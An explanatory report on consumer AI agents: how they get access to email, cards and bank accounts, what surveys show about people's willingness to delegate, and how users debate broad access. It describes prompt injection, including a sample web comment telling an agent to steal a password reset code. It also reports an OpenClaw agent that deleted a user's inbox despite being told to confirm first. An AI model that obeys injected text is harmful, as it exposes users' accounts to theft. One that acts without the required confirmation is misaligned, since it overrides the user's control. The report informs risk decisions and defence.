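# Giving AI agents access to email, payment cards and bank accounts: how people weigh the cost

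## What is a personal AI agent, and what does access to an account let it do?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one person, using that person's accounts or accounts set up for the agent. Someone asks for a flight, a cheaper phone contract or a tidier inbox, and the agent works through websites, email and payment pages until it has a result or gets stuck. Agents available to consumers in late 2026 include Muse, from Facebook's owner Meta; dots, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's own computer. None of them can do much without permissions, which are specific powers the user gives the agent, such as reading email, sending email or paying with a card. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also makes a mistake or a theft more damaging.

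A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of a colleague's email: a chatbot can help draft the reply, while an agent can receive the message, work out an answer and send it. No one reviews what the agent does before it acts, unless the product or the user adds a check.

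Both run on the same kind of language model, and the software around the model makes it an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model; a tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search the web or send an email.) The software first puts together a list of messages containing its standing instructions, any stored information about the user, descriptions of the tools, and the request. The model reads the list and produces the next step, often a call to a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps. The user may see few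 of the messages in between, depending on the program and its settings. A timer or an incoming message can also start the loop without a new request from the user.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "book the dentist and pay the deposit". An agent with broad access might go about it like this:

| Step | Permission it uses | Read or write |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for the practice's last reminder, to find its name and booking link | Reading email | Read |
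| Look for a free morning | Reading the calendar | Read |
| Log in to the patient account on the practice's website | Using a login | Both |
| Choose a slot and fill in the form | Using a login | Write |
| Fetch the confirmation code that the practice sends by email | Reading email | Read |
| Pay the deposit | Paying with a card | Write |
| Enter the appointment in the calendar | Changing the calendar | Write |
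| Answer the practice's follow-up question | Sending email | Write |

The user wrote one sentence and will read one message at the end. How much they see in between depends on approval requests, in which the agent asks the user to confirm an action before taking it. Meta (2026) says Muse checks with the user before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Under those two rules, the user would see two of the eight steps. If the agent picked the wrong branch of the practice at step one, the user could first notice the mistake when asked to approve the payment, and only if they read the details.

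The list also gets shorter when the user gives the agent more details. If the user names the practice and two free mornings, the agent doesn't have to search old mail or look through the calendar. The confirmation code and the follow-up question still arrive by email, so the agent can do without the inbox only if the user also enters the code and replies to the practice themselves. If the user adds the appointment to the calendar too, the agent needs only the login and the card. This leaves the user with a few small chores, and they have to be available when the code arrives.

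The right-hand column separates read access from write access, as most permission settings do. Read access lets an agent see what is in an account, while write access lets it change the contents, send from the account or spend from it. Muse's users can let it read their mail without letting it send any, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that they can limit a permission to a particular task or service. Google divides Gmail access more finely. The documentation of Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, lists separate Gmail permissions for viewing messages, sending them, managing drafts and modifying mail, and one for full access.

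Read-only access prevents an agent from making mistakes such as deleting a message or buying the wrong thing. It protects much less against theft. An inbox contains private letters and bills, and it also receives codes for resetting the passwords to other accounts, so anyone who can read it may be able to get into those accounts.

That matters because agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in an email, web page or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. The loop makes this possible because it puts the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same list of messages, and the model has no reliable way to tell which of them it should follow. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four of the agents they examined. In an example from an OpenAI help page, a user asks an agent with access to their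 calendar and email to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent then reads a malicious comment on a website, which contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. Such thefts are possible when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

### The ways of giving access

An agent can get the same permission in several ways. These differ in how far the agent can go beyond the task, whether the service can tell the agent from its user, and how hard it is to end the agent's access.

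The easiest kind of access to control is a revocable connection with stated permissions. When a user links Gmail to Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral AI, Google asks on its own page which account to connect and requests consent for specific actions, according to Mistral AI's *How do I connect Gmail to Le Chat*. Under the standard used for this, OAuth 2.0, the user gives the password only to Google, which issues the assistant a separate key that works for the listed actions. Google can therefore tell the assistant's requests from the user's own. Withdrawing access takes a minute. *How to allow Snov.io to access your Google Account*, a guide for users of an email marketing service, tells them to open the security page of the Google account, find the list of third-party connections, select the app and delete its connections. The password stays the same and other apps keep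 working. Deleting a connection only stops new requests, so it does not remove mail that the app's maker has already copied.

The permissions on Google's page can be wider than the ones users think they chose. The email assistant alfred_ asks Google for permission to read mail, change labels and send. alfred_'s *Getting Started* explains that it needs the last of these to send replies the user approves, but Google's permission covers sending in general, and only alfred_'s own software requires the approval. The gap is larger with Writer's connector, which requests every Gmail permission, up to full access, and users grant them all even if they have switched off some of the tools. Settings inside the agent are still useful and can be quite precise. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes different settings for two accounts on the same app, so a user could be strict with a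 main inbox and looser with a spare one. But if the agent's software fails, or someone breaks into it, the damage can extend to anything allowed by the permissions the user granted through Google.

Credential sharing, which means giving an agent one's own username and password, has no such limit. The agent can do nearly everything the user can, including things unrelated to the task. The service cannot tell the two apart and records a login by its customer, which banks in particular object to. To end the access, the user has to change the password and close any open sessions. The risk also depends on where the password is stored. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to the internet. An outsider could use a misconfigured page of this kind to read every credential the agent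 used.

Muse and dots reduce that danger by keeping passwords in secure storage. The software fills in the password without showing it to the model, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it. Once logged in, however, the agent has the same powers over the account as before, and it still looks like the customer to the service.

An agent that enters a user's card details on a checkout page has the card number, expiry date and security code, which are enough to pay at many other shops. The purchase looks ordinary to the shop. To withdraw the agent's access, the user must cancel the card and then update every subscription charged to it.

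Newer products give the agent a substitute for the real card number. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a virtual card, which is a card number issued for a limited use, in this case a single purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, uses payment tokens, which replace the card number and work only for a stated agent, merchant or amount. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues the token, with its own security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. Shops can also recognise the agent if they set up their websites to verify its signed requests. For now, a shop's fraud system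 may decline an honest purchase if it recognises the buyer as an agent, because shops have spent years tuning these systems to stop automated buyers.

An agent can also work in a browser where the user has already logged in. ChatGPT agent, a 2025 OpenAI product, had its own browser, and OpenAI's help page advises users to take over the controls to enter passwords and other sensitive information rather than type them into the chat. After the login, the agent can see every page the user could see and press every button on it. Ordinary web pages have no read-only setting, so an agent that can read an account can also make changes to it unless the agent's maker adds restrictions. The agent works within the customer's session, so the website treats its actions as the customer's. Logging out ends the access, and *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, from AARP, the American organisation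 for older people, mentions a control in ChatGPT agent that closed all sessions at once. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and dots can connect to a user's PC if the user chooses. This widens the exposure, because the agent may then be able to reach any site the user has left logged in.

Some people keep the agent out of their own accounts and open separate ones for it, such as a new email address and a card that holds a fixed sum. The agent can read only what its user forwards or shares. To the service, the account belongs to a separate customer, and the user can close it without affecting anything else. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a friend of the writer who planned to give his agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit. The drawback is that the agent starts with an empty inbox, so in the dentist example it has no old reminder to search and its user must forward one.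 OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement with "specialist" dots that have their own identity and credentials, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* describes these as a preview for organisations. Individuals mostly have to set up the accounts by hand.

### From Operator to dots

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent of this kind, in early 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes it as an agent that uses its own browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. It often stopped for the user, and ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reported that OpenAI had trained it to ask for input at critical points such as passwords. When AARP's writer tried to buy a laptop, family flights and groceries with it, it got as far as the purchase and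 then needed permission, a login and payment details. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which asked before buying anything or sending an email and was trained to refuse bank transfers.

OpenClaw, by contrast, runs on the user's machine with a language model of the user's choice, and it can act without a prompt. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic, whose AI model is called Claude, raised trademark concerns, and a few days later he renamed it OpenClaw. Krebs on Security observes that it is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life. By May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A star is a bookmark, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of use.

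The large companies then built agents for people who would never install such a program. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can repeat a task on a schedule or whenever some event occurs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, free for most uses. A separate program called Sentinel checks each action that would reach the internet, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse also comes closer to users' bank accounts than ChatGPT agent did. It uses a connector from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, according to *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3.

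Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background, where OpenAI restricts it to read-only tools, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. For everything else, dots have built-in rules on when to ask permission, and users can add their own. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) lists the choices for each action: the dot may do it alone, must ask first, or may not do it at all.

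More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put daily users at roughly a quarter of that number, or about 2.5 million, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. Dots began with a much smaller public. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but at launch it offered dots to individuals only on paid plans. Pro starts at $100 a month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to Pro subscribers in the United States, who must approve every purchase. OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, the category or the period, according to The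 Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

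## What do people want agents to do for them, and where do they stop?

People who already use AI are most eager to hand over travel and communication tasks. They are more divided about money, and only about a quarter of people would let an agent pay on its own. That figure has to be worked out from payment surveys with different questions, mostly from companies that sell payment or security products. It also reflects what people say, which can differ from what they have let an agent do.

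### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Software picked each task at random from the five in its area, so the study covers 45 tasks and 2,601 ratings. For the main question, people rated how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4). They then rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to do the same task. They also rated their worry about personal data, the money they expected to save, and whether life would become less fulfilling if AI did the task.

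Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed closely by communication at 2.37. Mental health had the lowest, at 1.51. Personal finance averaged 2.07, close to the middle, but opinions were split. People answered "the entire amount" for 17.0% of the finance tasks and "none" for 18.7%, compared with 15.0% and 16.0% across all tasks. Communication had the highest share of "the entire amount" answers, at a quarter.

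The five communication tasks don't show that people are happy to let an agent run their email. They were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Only the first mentions email, and it covers drafting, not sending. The finance tasks were analysing financial statements, combining information from several accounts, managing subscriptions, budgeting and monitoring a credit score. An agent could do most of these with read access, but managing subscriptions includes cancelling and renewing them. None of the five finance tasks involved paying a shop or transferring money, so the 2.07 mostly measures people's willingness to let AI look at their finances and give advice.

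One travel task included booking flights and hotels, which normally means paying for them. But on average fewer than 60 people rated each task, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare individual tasks.

Trust in the agent was the factor most strongly associated with wanting more automation. In a regression that accounts for each person having answered nine times, each extra point on the five-point trust scale went with 0.47 more on the 0-to-4 automation scale, with the other factors held equal. The increase was 0.20 for wanting the AI to take the lead, 0.16 for having used AI for that task before, and 0.07 for each point of expected savings. Each point of worry about a less fulfilling life went with a decrease of 0.08.

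Concern about privacy made almost no difference to how much automation people wanted. Its coefficient was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043. Even at the upper end of that interval, moving four points from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" would change the amount of automation someone wanted by only about 0.17. The same move on the trust scale would change it by 1.9. The estimate for privacy concern is fairly precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the near-zero effect.

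This result is harder to interpret because the model holds trust constant, and fear for their data may be one reason people distrust an agent. If so, the figure for trust already includes part of the effect of privacy concerns. The model also adjusts for the area of life, which removes any effect of people worrying more about finance and mental health (both averaged 3.32 out of 5) than about learning (2.34). It therefore shows only that, among people who trusted the agent equally and were considering the same kind of task, the worried ones wanted about as much automation as the rest, which doesn't mean that people don't care about privacy.

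Everyone in the sample had used AI, so it excluded people whose privacy worries had kept them away from AI altogether. Of those included, 62% had a positive view of AI, and more than half used a chatbot at least daily.

People did not offer to pay much for the help. The median offer was $5 a month to automate a communication task, and the same for a finance task. Across all areas, about 30% of the monthly offers were zero. Each offer was for one task, so it can't be compared directly with the subscription price of an agent that does many, but the offers give a rough idea of the benefit people would weigh against the risk.

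### How many want to approve what the agent does?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their coding of the written answers only partly supports this.

Anyone who wanted at least a little automation briefly described how the AI should do the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight categories, and an answer could fall into several. In 48.0% of them, people asked the AI to act for them or produce the finished product. In 66.2%, they asked it to help, such as by suggesting, explaining or analysing. People explicitly asked for a chance to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the answers, or about 190. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

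In 25.6% of answers, people asked for both help and action. Subtracting these leaves 40.6% in which they asked only for help and 22.4% in which they asked only for action. The largest group therefore wanted something closer to an adviser than to a closely supervised agent. An adviser never acts, so it has nothing to submit for approval. The balance varied by task, and in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to do it.

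The paper's interpretation is still reasonable. The question didn't mention approval, and people tend to leave out what they take for granted. Someone who writes "book the cheapest flight" may well assume they will see a confirmation page before paying. People who wanted no automation at all, presumably the most cautious, never saw the question.

A survey that did mention approval got a much higher figure. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. NORC recruits its panel from randomly selected households, which makes the sample more trustworthy than one of people who signed up online. One question listed things that might make people more comfortable with agents making financial decisions for them. 45% chose being able to approve each action, and 47% chose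 being able to reach a human who could override or stop the agent. A quarter said that nothing would make them comfortable.

So the 8.8% probably understates the demand for approval by a wide margin, at least where money is involved. But more than half of Consumer Reports' respondents did not choose approval even when it was listed as an option.

### What OpenClaw's users write about access

Both of those surveys asked people to imagine an agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had installed one or tried to. The researchers collected every Reddit post and comment they could find from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or either of its earlier names. They found 1.1 million, nearly all of them comments.

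A language model first discarded everything that was not a first-person account, which left about 187,000 items. A second pass, by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, picked out one passage from each and labelled it in up to four ways:

- the human value at stake, such as privacy or affordability;
- the part of the agent involved;
- whether the agent had met or failed that value;
- any consequence for the writer.

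The final sample holds 73,093 posts, and 44,767 of them mention a consequence.

Almost three-quarters of the posts were about whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do by itself, or what it cost to run. Ma and colleagues put security, privacy and similar values in a separate group about what the agent may access. Their percentages imply that this group has about 7,200 posts, or one in ten. The writers were less satisfied in this group than in the others. The model classified the agent as having met the value in 44% of these posts, compared with 77% of those about what it could do by itself.

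Among the posts about access, 719 had risk as their main consequence. Ma and colleagues report that these posts described access the user had granted rather than harm the user had suffered. One writer was afraid to connect the agent to a company's data. Another complained that the default settings let anyone who found the machine's address take control of the agent.

This description doesn't show that harm is rare. The label covered harm that a writer "clearly anticipated" as well as harm that had happened, so it was bound to include worries. The description also rests on one researcher's reading of 20 passages sampled from the 719. Even if none of the 20 had mentioned actual damage, up to about 14% of the full set, or some 100 posts, could still do so at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw users were harmed and never wrote about it on Reddit.

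The posts show both worry about giving agents access and appetite for it. Some users kept adding permissions, including one who was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". Others set limits first, like the user who ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Among posts about access where the main consequence was how well the agent did a task, the model classified the value as met in 76%. The passages the researcher read from these posts tended to describe useful work done within limits chosen in advance.

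Six people checked the study's labels on 400 posts, but they could see the model's answers before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. The model was also less reliable on the rarer categories. The study counts posts rather than people, so one frequent poster may appear many times. All of the posts concern a single product in its first months, when it attracted people willing to install experimental software on their own computers, so Muse's users may be quite different.

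### Why the payment surveys disagree

Most of the organisations behind the payment surveys have a commercial interest in the results. The Paypers reports an October 2026 survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,750 consumers in five European countries by Ecommpay, which processes payments. *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce*, in Digital Transactions, reports a YouGov survey of 2,080 UK adults for ACI Worldwide, which also processes payments. Deloitte, which surveyed bank customers, advises banks.

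PYMNTS is a trade publisher that covers the payments industry and also does research for companies in it, including for Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026). Visa's report draws on 5,241 consumers in three countries and urges merchants to prepare for agents that pay. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) gives PYMNTS's own figures for the 2026 shopping season. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports a survey of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada by Forrester, a research firm that sells its findings to businesses.

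These interests don't all pull the same way. A fraud-prevention company gains when businesses think customers are nervous, while a card network gains when shops think customers are ready. The wording of the questions varies at least as much:

| Survey | What the agent would do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SEON, in The Paypers | Use card details for a purchase the person requested | 50% uncomfortable |
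| Consumer Reports | Buy routine products when they run low, without approval each time | 64% uncomfortable |
| Forrester | Complete a purchase and pay autonomously, even with limits set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |
| Deloitte | Act on the person's finances without approval | 83% would feel anxious |
| PYMNTS | Shop and pay | 24% willing |
| Ecommpay, in Salivio | Complete purchases with the person's approval | 13.9% want this |
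| ACI Worldwide, in Digital Transactions | Follow guidance in day-to-day buying | 19% trust it to |

People are least uncomfortable when they have asked for the purchase and more uncomfortable when the agent decides. That fits the idea that they mind losing the decision more than sharing the card, although the samples differ too much to prove it. Ecommpay's figure doesn't necessarily contradict this. Few people said they wanted its agent, even though it needs approval, but many could be comfortable with such an agent and have no use for it.

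In a 13-country survey that Forrester ran for Experian, a credit-reference company, 54% accepted an agent applying for credit on their behalf. This is the oddest result because, compared with PYMNTS's 24% for shopping, it would mean that more people trust an agent to apply for credit than to shop for them.

The gap between 54% and 24% almost certainly reflects differences between the surveys more than what people think of loans and shopping. When Consumer Reports asked the same people about five actions in the same words, applying for a loan or card was the least acceptable. It made 74% uncomfortable, compared with 64% for routine purchases, 62% for trading investments, 57% for moving money between accounts to avoid fees and 56% for switching to cheaper insurance or credit. But its question described an agent that applies "when it decides I might need more credit", without approval each time.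 Someone who has already decided to borrow and wants help with the form could accept an agent that applies for credit but reject that one.

Experian also has a clear commercial interest. In April 2026 it launched Agent Trust, a service that verifies the link between a consumer and an agent (Experian, 2026). It also surveyed more than 2,000 US consumers that month, and this time its headline was that they resist AI in high-stakes decisions. That announcement promotes Agent Trust too. Experian can use findings of either enthusiasm or fear to market the service.

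PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart* described many consumers as open to agents that handle an entire transaction. But PYMNTS's 2026 report found that while half of Americans had bought something with AI's help, consumers' willingness "stops as the agent gets closer to the money".

Three of the surveys suggest that about a quarter of people would let an agent pay without checking with them first. PYMNTS found that 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay. In Consumer Reports' survey, 64% were uncomfortable with automatic routine purchases and 12% were unsure, which leaves 24%. In Forrester's, three-quarters were unwilling, which leaves at most a quarter. The estimate is reasonable because the results are similar and two of the three organisations have no agent or payment product to sell. Forrester adds that the few who would accept autonomous payment would mostly limit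 it to routine or cheap items, or to purchases under strict rules.

### What people say and what they do

In SEON's survey, 68% of respondents said they use an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, yet only 15% would share financial information with one. Even if everyone in that 15% is a weekly user, that leaves 53% of the whole sample who use an agent every week but would not share financial information with one.

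The contradiction shrinks because most of SEON's weekly users must have been counting chatbots such as ChatGPT as agents. Sixty-eight per cent of US adults is around 180 million people, while Muse had gained about 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October, and individuals could get dots only on a paid plan. Planning meals with a chatbot requires no bank details, so someone can do it every week and still refuse to share them without being inconsistent. People were more willing to share their location (38%) or calendar (34%), though 32% would share nothing.

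A better test would compare what people say they would allow with what they have already allowed. The closest to this is *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, conducted for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. When asked whether they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, 13% said yes and 70% said no. About 16% already used AI for some personal finance task, and 14% of those said they gave it ongoing access to their "personal data, accounts, or software". That is roughly 108 people, or 2% of the sample.

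About six times as many people were willing in principle as had done anything of the kind. The true gap is probably wider, because the 2% includes people who had connected only a spreadsheet or a folder of documents. The question also does not separate official bank connections from customers handing over their passwords. Uploading documents such as bank statements was more common, and 24% of those using AI for their finances had done it. An upload gives the AI a copy of past transactions but no access to the account.

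This finding runs against the common suspicion that people say they are cautious but still click "allow". It doesn't refute that suspicion, because the FCA relied on people's own reports, and some may have forgotten or never understood a connection they approved. Some people also seem to use AI without trusting it, since only 21% of those who had used AI trusted such tools to handle personal information responsibly.

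Consumer Reports found even less use in the United States in autumn 2025. 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI made decisions or took actions for them without fixed rules, and most of that 1% described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection or scheduled transfers. Another 29% were unsure whether they had used one.

Those answers predate Muse, which can connect to bank accounts, so they may already be out of date. Meta's figures show how many people set Muse up and how many use it daily, but not how many connected an inbox or a bank or later withdrew the permission, which would settle the question. Forrester cites Apple Pay as a precedent for slow change. More than ten years after its launch, only one in four US online adults had paid with it in the previous three months. But Apple Pay only changed how people pay, while an agent can also do the shopping, so people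 could adopt agents faster.

### Who people think should pay for a mistake

SEON asked who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Of the 885 people who gave an opinion, 65% chose the company behind the agent, 14% chose themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% their bank or card provider. Fewer than half of the sample gave an opinion, so the people who chose the company behind the agent made up about 28% of everyone surveyed.

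Consumer Reports asked about an agent that a financial company supplies to its customers, and got what looks like the opposite answer. If the agent made a harmful financial decision, 33% would hold the financial company most responsible, and only 6% the technology company that built the agent. Another 25% said whichever of the two was more at fault, and 14% said it could be either company or the customer, depending on the situation. People in both surveys seem to blame whoever gave them the agent. Forrester's respondents likewise expected the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase. An earlier YouGov survey on AI shopping, from 2025, found no clear consensus.

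Very few people blamed themselves, and the questions made it easy not to. SEON asked about fraud, and Consumer Reports specified that the agent had acted "without your specific approval". Neither asked about purchases that users had approved without reading the details, or that followed careless instructions. Blame is harder to assign in those cases, and products that ask before every payment will produce many of them.

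Banks are also unsure who is liable. In September 2026 six of them, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS, they complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and said consumers don't know whom to turn to when things go wrong. Banks handle many of these disputes, so they have an interest in getting AI companies and shops to share the cost.

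Some people also believe in protections that do not exist. The FCA asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong, and 40% of people knew that there is no formal route to compensation. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% picked at least one remedy that isn't available, such as a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, compared with 21% of everyone. The question was about advice, and the rules for payments are different. In Consumer Reports' survey, 44% said they would be more comfortable if they knew they would get all their money back after an agent's mistake, almost as many as said the same about approving each action.

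## How do users argue for and against broad access?

Surveys show how many people would let an agent pay, but not how they reach that decision. People who have installed an agent explain their reasons at length online, usually in arguments. Nearly all agree that extra permissions make an agent more useful and more dangerous, but they disagree about how much more, and about which accounts to withhold. Much of the debate dates from early 2026 and concerns OpenClaw, which came with few safeguards and left users to choose its permissions.

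### Brandon Wang's case for access

Brandon Wang's *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)* is one of the most detailed arguments for broad access. Wang ran OpenClaw at home on a Mac mini that stayed on all day. The agent could read his text messages, including the codes that websites send to confirm a login. It could also log in to his bank, use his calendar, contacts and notes, and browse the web for him. He acknowledged that it could, in theory, empty his bank account.

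In return, the agent did a lot of small jobs, many without a new request. Every 15 minutes it checked his new texts, added anything he had promised to do the next day to his calendar, and held any meeting times he had offered. It tracked more than 30 prices and checked the photos in holiday listings to make sure no pull-out bed shared a room with another bed. It looked for restaurant tables on evenings when he and his partner were both free, and it booked dentist appointments after confirming the time with him.

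Wang compared the agent to his human assistant, who works abroad and whom he has never met. She has his credit card details, access to his calendar, copies of his flight confirmations and a document with his family's passport numbers. She could misuse the card, a thief could take her computer, or someone could impersonate Wang and ask her for information. He accepts these risks because she couldn't do the job otherwise, and he concludes that "the help and the risk are inseparable". With an agent, he instead accepts the risks of prompt injection, model errors, his own setup mistakes and the unpredictability of a new technology.

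The comparison shows that sensible people already give strangers a great deal of access. It shows less about agents, because Wang calls the two sets of risks completely different, and someone can reasonably accept one and refuse the other. The comparison also supports giving an agent limited access at first, since many people who take on an assistant would start with a separate email address and a card with a low limit, and would keep the assistant out of their bank account.

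"Inseparable" is also too strong. The agent has to read Wang's texts to notice a promise or a meeting, but it sees the login codes only because they arrive in the same place. One of his critics, rao-v, suggested keeping such codes away from the agent and asking companies for a better method than text messages. rao-v was commenting in *A sane but bull case on Clawdbot / OpenClaw*, the discussion of the essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. If Wang withheld the codes, he would have to enter some himself, but the agent could still manage his calendar.

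The bank login is harder to explain, because none of the uses Wang describes needs it. The agent watches prices, but he gives no example of it buying anything. When he wanted running shoes for his partner, it made him a detailed reminder to buy them. He says the agent logs in to the bank, so he presumably had a purpose in mind. But although he argues that each added risk brings more help, he doesn't say how the bank login helped, and it is the permission with perhaps the largest possible loss.

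He did set limits. The agent ran on a separate machine and couldn't send a text without his approval. He kept it off social networks, gave it only some of his logins, and told it which web address to start from instead of letting it browse freely. He revoked permissions that turned out not to be useful.

Even so, Wang wanted to give the agent more access, and admitted that "the value accumulated faster than my caution could keep up". This explains how people come to grant permissions, but doesn't justify granting them. The benefits appear every day, while serious harm is rare and comes all at once, so a user who goes by experience will keep adding permissions until something goes wrong. OpenClaw was at most about three months old when Wang wrote. If serious failures happened at random once a month on average, about one user in 20 would still have none in three months. If they happened once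 a year on average, nearly four in five users would have none in that time.

Users of Instinct, a newer, invitation-only agent, may be going through something similar. *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, describes a cycle in which each successful task leads the user to request another and the agent to ask for more permissions. Instinct grew from about 200 friends and relatives of its founder to more than 100,000 users by mid-September 2026. Wang knew what he was risking, but the investor Michael Mignano, whom the privacy vendor Captain Compliance quotes, expects such products to make people increasingly willing to hand over passwords without knowing how companies store them.

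### The replies on Hacker News

Some commenters objected to the comparison with a human assistant. okinok thought the law would offer some protection if an assistant misused a card, but doubted that a bank or insurer would side with a customer whose own bot had drained the account. An assistant also has a job and a reputation to lose, while the sender of a malicious email is usually anonymous. The legal objection is weaker for Wang's own assistant than for most, since suing someone abroad whom he has never met could cost more than he had lost. In practice he would turn to his card issuer, so the most important factor is whether the bank or card company refunds the loss, and it may treat a card payment differently from a transfer.

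grugdev42 argued that there is only so much damage a human assistant can do, whereas an AI can do far more in a short time. This is true of harm that would take a person some effort, such as deleting thousands of emails or writing to everyone in an address book. One OpenClaw user, whose post Willison reproduced, had told the agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete the inbox and had to run to the computer to stop it. Speed matters less with a bank login, because a dishonest assistant could send off the whole balance about as quickly as an agent could. For money, the amount within reach is the better measure of danger.

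The same commenter expected nothing to go wrong, but preferred to stay less productive and never face the consequences if something did. These views are consistent, and people buy insurance for the same reason. Someone can accept all of Wang's claims about how well the agent works and still turn it down.

Others questioned how useful the agent would be. suralind thought doing the essay's tasks by hand would take about as long as checking the agent's work. endymion-light, who would use OpenClaw for notes and drafts, needed no more than two minutes for an online checkout. At that rate, an agent would save someone who buys something twice a week only about three and a half hours a year, before subtracting the time it takes to describe each purchase and read the approval request.

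This objection is weaker against the jobs that Wang valued most. He agreed that creating a calendar event is trivial, but said the benefit was that the agent noticed from his texts that he needed one. Few people would check 30 prices every few hours by hand. A commenter called munificent doubted that anyone is so busy, and suspected that most people feel better for doing some chores themselves. That may be right, but it is a view about how to live, which evidence about agents can't settle. A stronger objection came from dcre, who pointed out that someone with a personal assistant is far from ordinary. The people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed did not offer to pay much for such help. Wang's experience could therefore be a poor guide for most other people, even if he is right about his own life.

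The sharpest disagreement was about trust. Wang trusts his human assistant partly because she has been reliable over time, and he came to trust the agent by asking for screenshots as it worked. siliconc0w replied that it makes no sense to build trust with a bot. The bot may work today, but tomorrow someone may publish a malicious skill (an add-on for OpenClaw), tamper with software the agent depends on, or find the right wording for a prompt injection.

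If a bot has booked a dentist appointment correctly ten times, it will probably do so again, as long as the model and the website stay the same.

A good record is much weaker evidence about how an agent will handle attacks, because those ten bookings probably included none. In a Hacker News discussion that Jayakumark took part in, a commenter treated social engineering (tricking a person into giving up information or access) as the human equivalent of prompt injection. A human assistant who has been loyal for ten years can also fall for a good impersonation, but an attacker gets only a few tries before the assistant becomes suspicious. With OpenClaw, the attacker can practise on a private copy indefinitely, then use whatever works against everyone with a similar setup.

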